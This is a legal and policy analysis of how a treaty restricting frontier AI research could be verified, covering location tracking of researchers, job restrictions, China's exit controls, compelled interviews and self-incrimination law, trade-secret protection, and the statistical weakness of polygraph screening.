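A government could use phone location records to find out where researchers had been without asking them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location data from his phone company, with about 100 points a day. It had a court order, but not a warrant based on probable cause. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search, because such records reveal a person's family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations. The government generally needs a warrant to get even seven days of such records.

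Judges issue warrants on evidence about a particular crime, so officials could not get one for every former employee of a lab. Some US agencies have bought location data from brokers instead, on the theory that *Carpenter* does not cover purchases. That theory would be a weak legal basis for a permanent program aimed at named people. Such a program would also conflict with US security policy. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling Chinese buyers the precise locations of more than 1,000 US devices. The rule has an exception for international agreements, but under Article IX the government could give a council that includes China the kind of information it forbids companies to sell.

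Airline records are less revealing than phone records, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has limited their use too. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger data to national police units. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian civil liberties group, the court upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly, in line with its earlier ruling on passenger data for Canada. Police may use the data only against terrorism and serious crimes connected with air travel. Belgium could not let its intelligence services use it for general monitoring. After six months, the police may keep a passenger's data only with objective evidence of a risk.

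The court also ruled that a member state may collect data on all flights inside the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and must otherwise choose particular routes or airports. An office checking compliance with an AI agreement therefore could not search passenger data for Camille's name. The EU would first have to add restricted research to the directive's list of serious crimes, and even then a routine check on someone nobody suspected would probably be unlawful. If she took a train to Brussels, she would usually leave no border record.

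### Limits on later jobs

Recording a former researcher's new employer restricts her much less than forbidding her to take the job. Article IX proposes only recording, but a government worried about secret projects might want to keep former frontier researchers out of nearby fields such as chip design or robotics.

A 1998 Lithuanian law barred former KGB officers for ten years from public service and from many private-sector jobs, including those in banking, law, telecommunications, security companies and teaching. Juozas Sidabras lost his job as a tax inspector, and Kęstutis Džiautas his as a prosecutor. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the private-sector ban was discriminatory and affected their private lives disproportionately. A state has much less reason to demand loyalty from a bank clerk than from its own officials. The law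 also didn't define the banned jobs clearly, and it took effect 13 years after Sidabras had left the KGB and nine years after Džiautas had.

Former AI researchers would have an even stronger case, since they had not served a repressive state. The government could answer that it was worried about their skills rather than their loyalty. That would be a more rational reason to exclude someone from a lab that trains large models, but a poor reason to keep her out of a bank.

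The U.S. Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down a law that made it a crime for anyone who had been a Communist Party member in the past five years to serve as a union officer. The Court reasoned that Congress could ban a dangerous activity for everyone but could not presume that members of one group would engage in it. A statute that barred former employees of named labs from AI jobs would be open to the same challenge.

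Employers can't easily restrict researchers' later jobs. California has voided most noncompete agreements since the 19th century, and since 2024 this has included agreements signed in other states. A San Francisco researcher can therefore move to a rival the next day, as long as she doesn't take trade secrets. French courts enforce noncompete agreements only if they are limited in time and place, protect a legitimate interest of the company, and require it to pay the employee while they last. In the UK, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some researchers to stay out of work for up to a year before joining a competitor.

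A restriction is easier to defend if the researchers under it are paid, because they lose less. In *Berkovich*, the extra pay ended with the job, but the travel ban continued. A treaty that kept a few hundred leading researchers away from certain work for a year or two could compensate them, much as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists.

US law offers two narrower models. Since 2022 it has generally barred people who held certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and green-card holders from helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips unless they had a license. Within days, several companies told their American staff to stop such work. The chip rule restricted only one kind of work, so the engineers could still live in China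 and take other jobs there.

An AI agreement that banned restricted research would already do the same. Only the difficulty of detecting violations could justify any further limit on a researcher's career. Requiring researchers to report new employers would usually be enough for inspectors to know where to look.

### China's exit rules

Several of these limits would not restrain China, the other main party to the proposed agreement. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, and its researchers cannot turn to a court like the European Court of Human Rights.

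New rules on leaving and entering China took effect on September 15, 2026. Citizens who break regulations on exporting or importing technology may be barred from leaving if the violation endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026)). Those who commit offenses abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. A national ministry or a provincial government makes that decision (Mok, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026)). A Singapore-based political scientist told AFP that such offenses "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

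Chinese officials could apparently stop people from leaving the country even without the new rules. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese trade-security organization CISTEC, cites reports that China stopped the chief executive of the AI startup Manus from leaving in March, while Meta was trying to buy the company. CISTEC thinks the new rules give such bans a clear legal basis.

The published rules add no general requirement for ordinary citizens to get approval to travel, as 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读*. But the government has reportedly imposed an unpublished one on selected AI staff. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before going abroad. Some have had to hand their passports to their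 employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The article adds that this is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of all restricted staff.

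China could therefore start monitoring researchers' whereabouts almost as soon as it signed a treaty, and might already have most of the information. France would need to pass a law, which a court could then strike down. If both countries had promised the same tracking, China could accuse France of breaking the treaty when French judges were only protecting their citizens. So a treaty should require no more tracking than the courts of its strictest member allow.

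China's travel restrictions would also weaken verification inside China. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most useful sources and suggests offering them and their families asylum. A researcher in Hangzhou might be unable to accept that offer if her employer holds her passport and her husband needs approval to travel. Inspectors would also need China's permission to take her abroad for a safe interview. Letting interviewees and their close relatives leave the country would help the agreement more than exchanging lists of where they live.

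Foreign researchers also risk being kept from leaving China. The country's exit law lets officials stop foreigners who are suspects in criminal cases, and CISTEC thinks it might also cover those who break export-control rules. If American and European researchers had to notify the verification body of their trips, Chinese officials with access to the notices would know who was about to land in Beijing. Any advance notice should go only to the traveler's own government.

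### Testing "whereabouts"

Article IX does not define monitoring whereabouts, which could mean several things that courts would treat differently. The broadest is continuous location tracking by phone. It would need individual warrants in the United States, and in Europe it would go well beyond the schedules that French athletes file. A government would also struggle to show that it was necessary, because the treaty's supporters do not seem to need it. Scher's list of 28 verification mechanisms does not include travel tracking, and Scher and colleagues dropped it from their revision of the treaty.

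Requiring researchers to get permission for every trip would probably fail in France under *Bartik*. In the United States, the requirement would be vulnerable under *Aptheker* if it covered everyone who had once done the research. It might survive if it covered only a few people who still had access to model weights, applied only to travel to one or two named countries, and made officials give reasons that a court could review. The UK would have more room to restrict travel than France because it never ratified Protocol 4, but a researcher there could still argue that the rule interfered disproportionately with her private life.

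Requiring advance notice of travel is easier to defend but not very useful. A researcher joining a secret project would call the trip a vacation, and officials without the power to stop her could do little except ask questions. Requiring reports after a trip has the same weakness, though prosecutors could charge her with filing a false report if other evidence later showed that she had lied.

Inspectors could learn most of what they need from a researcher's country of residence and current employer. In France, a clause with a good chance of surviving a legal challenge might cover people who had led restricted research within the past two years. They would have to tell the national office within 30 days if they moved abroad, took a job with an AI developer or chip designer, or spent more than three months in a country outside the agreement. They would not have to report a short trip, such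 as a week in Montreal. Late reports would be punished with a fine, and the duty would end after two years unless a judge extended it on specific evidence.

The clause would also produce few enough reports for someone to read each one and call the new employer. If the narrower duty covered 300 people and a third of them moved or changed jobs each year, the national offices would receive about 100 reports a year. Tracking the location of 5,000 people every day would create more than 1.8 million records a year, nearly all of them about commuting, shopping and family visits.

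## Requiring researchers to answer inspectors' questions

Inspectors who know where a researcher works may still need to ask her what she did there. If her country has made restricted research a crime, an honest answer could send her to prison. Democracies therefore limit how hard the state may press her to answer, and the limits depend on whether she faces a request, a manager's order, a subpoena or a criminal penalty for silence.

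### The interview rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors question the employees of private companies. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows them to interview any staff at the site they are visiting, with representatives of the host government present. Those representatives can object that a question is irrelevant, but if the head of the inspection team insists, the team puts the question in writing and the government replies. When a government blocks an interview or an answer, the inspectors may record this in their report.

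The duty to cooperate falls on the government. The interview rule sets no penalty for employees who stay silent, and it doesn't mention providing them with a lawyer. After an alleged chemical attack, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a wider right to interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff.

Most interviews are routine. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016, since updated), inspectors ask plant and laboratory managers about their work during a tour of the site, then check the company's declaration against its production records and invoices. Two officials and a technical adviser usually escort them. The UK receives about ten inspections a year. A country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, at 12 hours' notice, but according to the guide, no country had ever done so. The convention is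 therefore a good precedent for asking a lab manager to explain a declaration, but not for questioning someone suspected of a secret experiment.

Having government officials in the room would help a researcher in London, since they could stop an improper question, but a researcher in Hangzhou might be too frightened to speak in front of them. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists without Iraqi officials present, and to take the scientists and their families abroad for the interviews. Earlier inspectors had unprecedented access for years, but Rotunda points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998) that they learned important facts about Iraq's chemical weapons only after a senior insider, Hussein Kamel, defected. An AI agreement should probably make private interviews the default and let the researcher bring her own lawyer.

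### How Congress fitted inspections to the Constitution

Congress set the American rules in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, whose warrant provisions are now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. The government must first ask the person in charge of the site for consent, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If that person refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence that anyone has broken the law.

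To get a warrant, the government must submit a sworn statement that the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force and that the site has to report data and accept routine inspections. The statement must also give the inspection's purpose and dates, list the areas and documents that inspectors want to see, and show that they chose the site by the convention's procedures. Sites with less dangerous chemicals must be chosen at random, and inspections of them may not bring the national total above 20 a year.

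A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act. The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let China refuse inspections on the same ground.

Anyone who willfully impedes an authorized inspection commits an offense. In 1998 the maximum civil penalty was $25,000 for each day, and a knowing violation could also bring up to a year in prison. The act doesn't specify whether an employee who won't answer questions is impeding an inspection. It describes the scope of an inspection as "all things within the premises", such as records, files and vehicles, so a prosecutor who charged an employee for staying silent would have a weak case.

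An FBI agent must accompany nearly every inspection team, but another section of the U.S. Code bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from doing so. Excluding those agencies keeps a treaty visit from turning into a pollution inspection, but the FBI agent's presence means a criminal investigator may hear whatever an employee admits. An AI agreement would be more likely to get frank answers if it kept criminal investigators out of routine interviews.

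The act also excludes personnel data and research data from inspections unless the convention requires them. That works for chemicals, because inspectors mostly need to know how much of a substance a plant made and where it went. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would be checking the research itself, so the same exclusion would cover most of what they needed to see. Drafters would have to list which research records and personnel facts inspectors could ask about.

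### The dispute over arms-control inspections

Lawyers had been arguing about such inspections for a decade before the act. Koplow (1988), in *Arms Control Inspection*, concluded that the Fourth Amendment would allow many kinds of verification, some only with a warrant, but would rule out others. That same year, Edward Tanzman published an article on whether inspectors needed warrants. In a 1994 paper with Barry Kellman, he relied partly on an exception for closely regulated industries, which inspectors may enter without a warrant if a statute controls their visits tightly enough. He also proposed that Congress stop courts from blocking inspections and let people claim damages afterward.

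Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to that proposal before a Senate subcommittee. He said it treated the right against unreasonable searches like property, which the government may take if it pays.

Rotunda's main authority was *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The owner of an Idaho business had turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* recounts that he kept refusing after a court ordered him to admit the inspector. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor. Rotunda reasoned that if the government needed a warrant to check a workplace for safety hazards, it surely needed one for chemical weapons inspections, which could extend to a private garage. He also argued that most of the businesses involved, such as soap makers, were not closely regulated.

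Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* raised a different objection, that the Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal authority to be properly appointed US officers, and foreign inspectors are not. A foreign official who could compel an American to answer questions would be exercising such authority. The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* suggests a solution. It makes it an offense to refuse, without reasonable excuse, a request from a police officer or an official escort that would help the inspection. Refusing only the foreign inspector does not count as this offense.

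The treaty's defenders replied that it already allowed for the Constitution's requirements. The Federation of American Scientists collected statements from several of them, including Attorney General Janet Reno. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, explained that American negotiators had insisted on the clause that lets governments take account of their constitutional rules. Koplow also thought the finished treaty could survive a court challenge.

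The treaty could comply with the Constitution, but only with legislation that met many of the critics' demands. The 1998 act requires warrants, bars the government from making contractors waive their constitutional rights, and lets companies claim compensation for stolen trade secrets.

The debate was mostly about searches, however, and a warrant to enter a building doesn't oblige anyone inside to talk. Defenders dismissed opponents' fear of forced self-incrimination, but the clause Chayes cited covers only property rights and searches and seizures. An AI agreement that depends on interviews would need to add the right to silence.

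### Voluntary interviews

A researcher who agrees to an interview can end it at any time, but answering questions carries some risk. In the United States, lying to a federal official is punishable by up to five years in prison. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that even a simple false "no" can be a crime.

Falling silent partway through questioning can also hurt a researcher. In *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), a man voluntarily answering police questions about two murders went quiet when they asked whether shells from the scene would match his shotgun. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use his silence against him because he had not expressly claimed his right to remain silent. A researcher who doesn't want to answer should therefore say that she is relying on the Fifth Amendment. She may bring a lawyer, but officials don't have to provide one unless they are holding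 her in custody.

British officials who suspect a researcher of a crime must caution her before questioning her about it, and she can get legal advice. If she says nothing and later relies in court on a fact she could reasonably have mentioned, the jury may count her silence against her but may not convict her on that alone.

Voluntary interviews raise the fewest legal problems, and they could still be useful if inspectors spoke separately to many people on the same project. Baker and colleagues think inconsistencies between accounts might expose a violation, but they are unsure how effective the method would be because that depends on how well accomplices lie.

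### Orders from an employer

A private company in San Francisco can usually dismiss an employee for refusing to answer its questions. The insurance broker Marsh & McLennan dismissed two executives who refused interviews about suspected bid-rigging, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissals in 2016. If the executives had talked, the company could have passed their answers to prosecutors, because the Fifth Amendment restricts only the government.

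The rule is different when the government threatens to fire someone for not answering. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), state investigators questioned police officers about fixing traffic tickets and told them they would lose their jobs if they didn't answer. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the answers to convict them. In a later case, the Court said that a government employer may dismiss someone who won't answer questions about her job, as long as the employer doesn't also demand that she give up this protection.

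A private company's interviews can fall under *Garrity* too. Deutsche Bank's lawyers interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, several times about interest-rate rigging, and he would have lost his job if he had refused. In 2019 a federal judge found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank, so the government had compelled his statements. Black gained little, since the judge also found that prosecutors had not used the statements against him.

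A law requiring labs to discipline anyone who refused to talk to inspectors would resemble the Deutsche Bank case much more than the Marsh case. Researchers who talked under that threat would be protected from having their statements used against them, whether or not Congress intended it. A government might accept this if it cared more about finding secret projects than about convicting individual engineers.

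Employees have a limited right to bring someone to such an interview. In *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the right of unionized employees to have a union representative present if they reasonably fear discipline. Since 2004, the National Labor Relations Board has denied that right to employees without a union, a group that includes most AI researchers. The company's lawyer may attend, but that lawyer works for the company and can tell it what the researcher says.

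In the UK, an employee may take a colleague or a union representative to a disciplinary hearing. This right generally doesn't cover an earlier interview that only gathers facts.

### Subpoenas and immunity

A subpoena is a legal order to give evidence. International inspectors would have no power to issue one in the United States, so they would have to ask a federal agency or prosecutor to issue it. A researcher who receives a subpoena must appear. She may refuse to answer any question whose answer could help convict her, but she must claim this right question by question.

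A researcher can't use the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination to withhold the lab's records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate her. Inspectors could therefore ask for a subpoena of the code and experiment logs first, then interview researchers about anything still unclear.

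The government can overcome a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a witness must answer if prosecutors can't use her testimony or any evidence derived from it. Prosecutors may still charge her, but they have to prove that all their evidence came from other sources. If she still refuses to testify to a court or grand jury, a judge can jail her for up to 18 months to make her talk.

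A researcher may have a lawyer beside her when a federal agency compels her to appear. At a grand jury, the lawyer has to wait outside, but the researcher can leave the room to ask for advice.

US immunity does not bind other countries. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), officials wanted to question a Lithuanian immigrant about his activities during the Second World War, and he feared prosecution in Lithuania or Israel. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect him against that risk. But it left open whether the Amendment would apply if the United States and its allies passed similar laws against an international crime, and the United States granted immunity to collect evidence for the others. An AI agreement might meet those conditions if it required every member to criminalize restricted research and share interview transcripts. Congress could avoid the problem by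 forbidding officials to send compelled testimony to foreign prosecutors.

### Criminal penalties for silence

The US Constitution doesn't allow the government to punish a researcher for refusing to give an answer that could incriminate them. This protection also applies to forms. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax, because registering would have helped prosecutors show that he was breaking other laws. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop and give their names after an accident, because the law applied to all drivers and most accidents involve no crime. Congress could therefore probably require every AI developer to report routine facts about its computing clusters, but it couldn't make a researcher file a form admitting to restricted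 research.

European law gives inspectors more power to compel answers but restricts how prosecutors can use them. Ernest Saunders ran the brewer Guinness during a takeover in 1986. Government inspectors questioned him nine times about a scheme to support the company's share price, and he faced up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. At his trial, prosecutors read the transcripts to the jury over three days. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this had made his trial unfair. The court added that the right to silence does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

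Punishing someone for refusing to answer can also violate the right to silence. In *Heaney and McGuinness v. Ireland* (2000), two men had received six-month sentences for refusing to account for their movements after a bombing. Ireland cited the threat from terrorism, but the European Court ruled that security concerns could not justify destroying the essence of the right. The court would probably also reject public safety as a justification for compelling answers about AI in this way.

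However, the court accepted a narrow question in *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007). British law requires a car's owner to name whoever was driving when a camera recorded it speeding. The court reasoned that people who keep cars accept certain duties, and that owners had to disclose only one fact. A government could try the same argument for a licensed AI lab if it asked only who had launched a particular training run. A demand that researchers describe all their work since the ban would be much harder to defend.

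The UK Parliament restricted the use of compelled answers after *Saunders*. The Serious Fraud Office can still order a person to answer questions, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. But prosecutors generally can't use her answers against her unless she lied or later contradicts them. This is the most practical model for an AI inspectorate in Europe, because it produces information without forcing someone to convict herself.

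### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Trade secrets affect which questions inspectors should ask, because an AI researcher could give away a valuable training method in one answer. A chemical inspector who wants to steal a process, by contrast, may need samples or blueprints. Answering "Did this run use more computing power than the limit?" reveals much less than answering "How did you make it more efficient?"

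A researcher who voluntarily answers an inspector's questions may be breaking her confidentiality agreement. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to American officials or a lawyer in order to report or investigate a suspected crime, but it doesn't mention international inspectors. To protect her, the lab would have to release her from the agreement in writing, or Congress would have to add inspectors to the Act. The agreement doesn't excuse her from answering a subpoena, though a judge can limit who sees her testimony. If the lab orders her to answer, the order counts as its permission.

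Chemical inspectors who steal secrets would be hard to punish because they have diplomatic immunity, though the head of their organization can waive it. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, written before the convention was finished, Carnahan suggested a clear policy of waiving immunity whenever a country produced credible evidence of industrial espionage. He acknowledged that a government might invent accusations to intimidate inspectors. He also described draft guidelines under which the most sensitive information, such as plant blueprints, would never leave the site. AI inspectors could likewise leave their detailed interview notes at the lab and take away only their conclusions.

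The U.S. Congress tried to solve the problem with an act that makes the federal government pay. A company can sue the United States, and if it produces enough initial evidence that an inspector took its secrets, the government has to disprove the claim. Officials who leak confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years. The act also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct has cost the government money. Compensation would be harder to calculate for a training method that a rival state had already used.

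### What EU investigators may ask

EU competition law gives investigators wide access to companies, but under Regulation 1/2003 the European Commission may formally interview only people who agree. During an inspection of a company's offices, Commission officials can also ask staff to explain facts and documents. If the answers are misleading, the Commission can fine the company but not the employee.

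In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions but need not admit that it broke the law. Individuals have a stronger right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a man challenged a €50,000 fine from Italy's financial regulator for not answering its questions about insider trading. The Court ruled that people may stay silent if their answers could expose them to criminal liability or to a penalty of a criminal nature. UK law is tougher on individuals, and the country's competition authority has been able to compel them to answer questions since 2014.

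The EU's AI Act gives the Commission no express power to question researchers about general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a model's provider, evaluate the model and request access to its source code. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission can adopt implementing rules for using these powers, which could provide for interviews with people who consent. But EU law doesn't let implementing rules create a duty to testify if the act itself doesn't contain one. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though lawyers dispute how far the exemption reaches. Compulsory interviews in Paris would therefore need new legislation that includes the right to silence.

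### Evaluators inside the labs

Some outsiders already talk to AI researchers without any legal power to make them answer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

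Evaluators who can read internal documents and talk to staff every day may learn more than an inspector who visits twice a year with a list of questions. But their access depends on the lab's consent. A company with something to hide could narrow the access agreement or let it lapse, and a researcher who ignored the evaluators would not be breaking the law.

A treaty could borrow the idea by having labs agree on interview rules in advance. The 1998 act already provides for "facility agreements", which list the areas and records at a chemical plant that inspectors may and may not examine. An AI lab's agreement could also list interview topics, guarantee each researcher a lawyer and release her from her confidentiality agreement for those topics. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed have asked for written rules of this kind.

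### One training run, two researchers

Suppose inspectors discover that the invented lab carried out a three-week training run in September without declaring it. Ruth Keller in San Francisco designed the method, and Owen Hughes in London checked the results. In this example, both countries have made restricted research a crime. The UK has also given its national AI office powers like those of the Serious Fraud Office, while the United States relies on subpoenas. Both researchers refuse to answer questions at every stage.

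| Pressure | Ruth, San Francisco | Owen, London |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors invite them to an interview | The inspectors note her refusal, and she faces no penalty | The same |
| The lab orders them to answer | The lab may dismiss her | The lab may dismiss him, but after two years in the job he can claim that this was unfair |
| Officials issue a formal demand | She must appear, but may refuse incriminating questions | He risks up to six months in prison unless he has a reasonable excuse |
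| Prosecutors grant immunity | A judge can jail her for up to 18 months if she still refuses | He needs no separate grant, because the law already limits the use of his answers |

Suppose both give in at the last stage. Ruth tells a grand jury that her manager ordered the run and told her to keep it out of the declaration. Prosecutors can use her testimony against the manager. They can also charge Ruth if they already have enough evidence from the lab's logs, so they should seal a dated copy of their file before she testifies.

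Owen's answers could jeopardize any prosecution of him in California. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out two traders' convictions for rigging interest rates because a key witness had read testimony that British regulators had compelled the traders to give. The court held that the Fifth Amendment bars the use of testimony compelled by a foreign government. If London sent Owen's transcript to the verification body, which then circulated it to every member, a prosecution witness might read it and American prosecutors might lose their case against him. The London office should keep the transcript and tell the inspectors only that the lab had failed to declare the September run.

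## Using lie detectors

A researcher who agrees to answer inspectors' questions may still lie to them. Scher suggests adding polygraphs to interviews, because even a weak signal could show inspectors whom to investigate further. But the main scientific review of polygraphs found them too inaccurate for picking out a few offenders among thousands of honest employees.

### What a polygraph measures

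A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Some questions are about the suspected offense, and others are for comparison. The examiner takes a stronger reaction to the questions about the offense as a sign of lying, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) explains.

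The usual theory behind the polygraph is that liars react because they are afraid of getting caught, but honest people can be afraid too. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already believe they are guilty. Both conditions could apply to a Chinese researcher at an American lab.

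Polygraphs work better when the examiner asks about a known event. A question such as "Did you start the training run on September 4?" has a clear answer. Screening tests people when no offense is known, so the questions have to be general, such as "Have you done any restricted research since the ban?" Two researchers who ran the same borderline experiment might disagree about whether it counted, and one of them could feel deceptive even when answering truthfully.

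The council found 57 studies good enough to use. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four added general questions like those used in screening. The council concluded that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It added that the studies probably overstate real-world accuracy, and that screening is almost certainly even less accurate. The American Polygraph Association cites 80 research projects with accuracy between 80 and 98 percent, but the Congressional Research Service notes that most of those also concerned specific events.

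### What private employers may not do

Congress largely banned lie detectors from private workplaces with the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*. A private employer may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a test. It also may not ask for the results of a test that someone else gave, or punish anyone for refusing one. Employees cannot sign these rights away in a contract, so employers cannot rely on consent, as they can for much other monitoring in San Francisco. The maximum fine, originally $10,000, has risen with inflation to more than $25,000, and employees can sue for reinstatement and lost pay.

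An employer may ask a particular employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, if she had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect her. The Labor Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Exemptions*, count the theft of trade secrets as a loss. They forbid random tests, and access alone does not normally justify suspicion. After OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room, it could perhaps have asked the engineer it had filmed there to take a test, but it could not have asked everyone with a badge for that floor.

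The rules also cover crimes committed through the employer's business. If Congress made restricted research a crime, a lab could therefore ask a researcher to take a test if it suspected her of secretly running a banned experiment on its chips. It would have to explain its suspicion to her in writing at least 48 hours beforehand. She could stop the test at any time, and the examiner could not ask about her politics, religion or union activity. The lab could not dismiss her for refusing the test, or for a bad result, without other evidence. It could report a confession to a government agency, but it would need a court order or her permission to hand over the rest of the results.

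### When the government could test a lab's staff

The Act does not apply to governments as employers, and it lets the federal government test the staff of some private contractors for counterintelligence purposes. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024) includes "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department, which in 2025 awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A similar exemption for FBI contractors covers only people who work on the contract. The Defense Department exemption has no such limit, so one military contract might expose a lab's entire staff to testing.

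Only the federal government may use the counterintelligence exemption, so it could not have the lab give the tests. The Labor Department defines counterintelligence as protection against things like espionage, sabotage and terrorism. Asking a researcher whether she works for a foreign intelligence service would clearly qualify, but asking whether she broke a research ban probably would not.

The Act restricts employers, so the police can still ask a suspect to take a polygraph. Treaty inspectors could perhaps ask a researcher to take one too, but she could refuse, and the lab could neither press her to agree nor receive the results. Congress would have to change the law before labs could make polygraphs part of a compulsory inspection.

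### France, the United Kingdom and Germany

Lie detectors are "almost unknown in Europe", according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*. France has no equivalent of the 1988 Act, but its labor code requires methods of assessing employees to be relevant to their purpose and any limits on employees' rights to be proportionate. The Paris office would have trouble defending a test with such weak scientific support, and it could not rely on consent, for the same reasons as with other monitoring.

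The UK has no specific ban either, though an employee dismissed for refusing a test could claim unfair dismissal, and data protection law would still apply. After a spy scandal in the 1980s, the British government planned to try polygraphs at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, but dropped the idea. It does use polygraphs on some serious sex offenders and terrorists after their release from prison. Prosecutors cannot use what these people say during a test as evidence against them in a criminal trial. This is a poor precedent for testing researchers, because it covers only people already convicted of a crime.

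German judges have been more skeptical. In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice called the standard polygraph methods completely unsuitable as evidence in criminal trials.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

After the US Energy Department began screening scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories, it commissioned the National Research Council's review. To show what screening would do, the council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. This means that if you picked one spy and one innocent employee at random, the spy would have the more suspicious chart 90 percent of the time. It does not mean that 90 percent of results are right. An index of 0.90 is generous, since typical values in the council's 52 sets of laboratory data ran from about 0.81 to 0.91.

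The examiner still has to decide how suspicious a chart must be before someone fails. If the scores of spies and innocent people form two bell curves of equal width, as is commonly assumed, an index of 0.90 puts the centers of the curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of spies then also catches roughly one innocent person in six (16 percent by the council's figures). If the threshold is raised until only about 0.4 percent of innocent people fail, the test catches just 20 percent of spies.

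| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 80% of 10 = 8 | 20% of 10 = 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 16% of 9,990 = 1,598 | 0.39% of 9,990 = 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | 8 of 1,606, or 0.5% | 2 of 41, or 5% |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

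The counts are the same for 10,000 AI researchers, 10 of whom are breaking a research ban. With the low threshold, someone who failed would be five times as likely as the average researcher to be a violator, which is the kind of weak signal Scher has in mind. But she would still have a 99.5 percent chance of being innocent. Doctors often follow an unreliable screening test with a better one, but the council knew of no better test for lying. Inspectors would have to investigate all 1,606 people who failed, which would take about 70 years of staff time if each case took one investigator two weeks. In the meantime, the 1,598 innocent researchers would be under suspicion of a crime, and some might lose access to their work. The council said that a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against an employee.

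Even with more violators, most of the people a polygraph accused could still be innocent. *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), by senior scientists at the Sandia weapons laboratory, gives a hypothetical example of 5,000 employees, 50 of them subversives, and a test that is right 90 percent of the time about both subversives and innocent people. The test would catch 45 subversives and accuse 495 innocent people, so 92 percent of those accused would be innocent.

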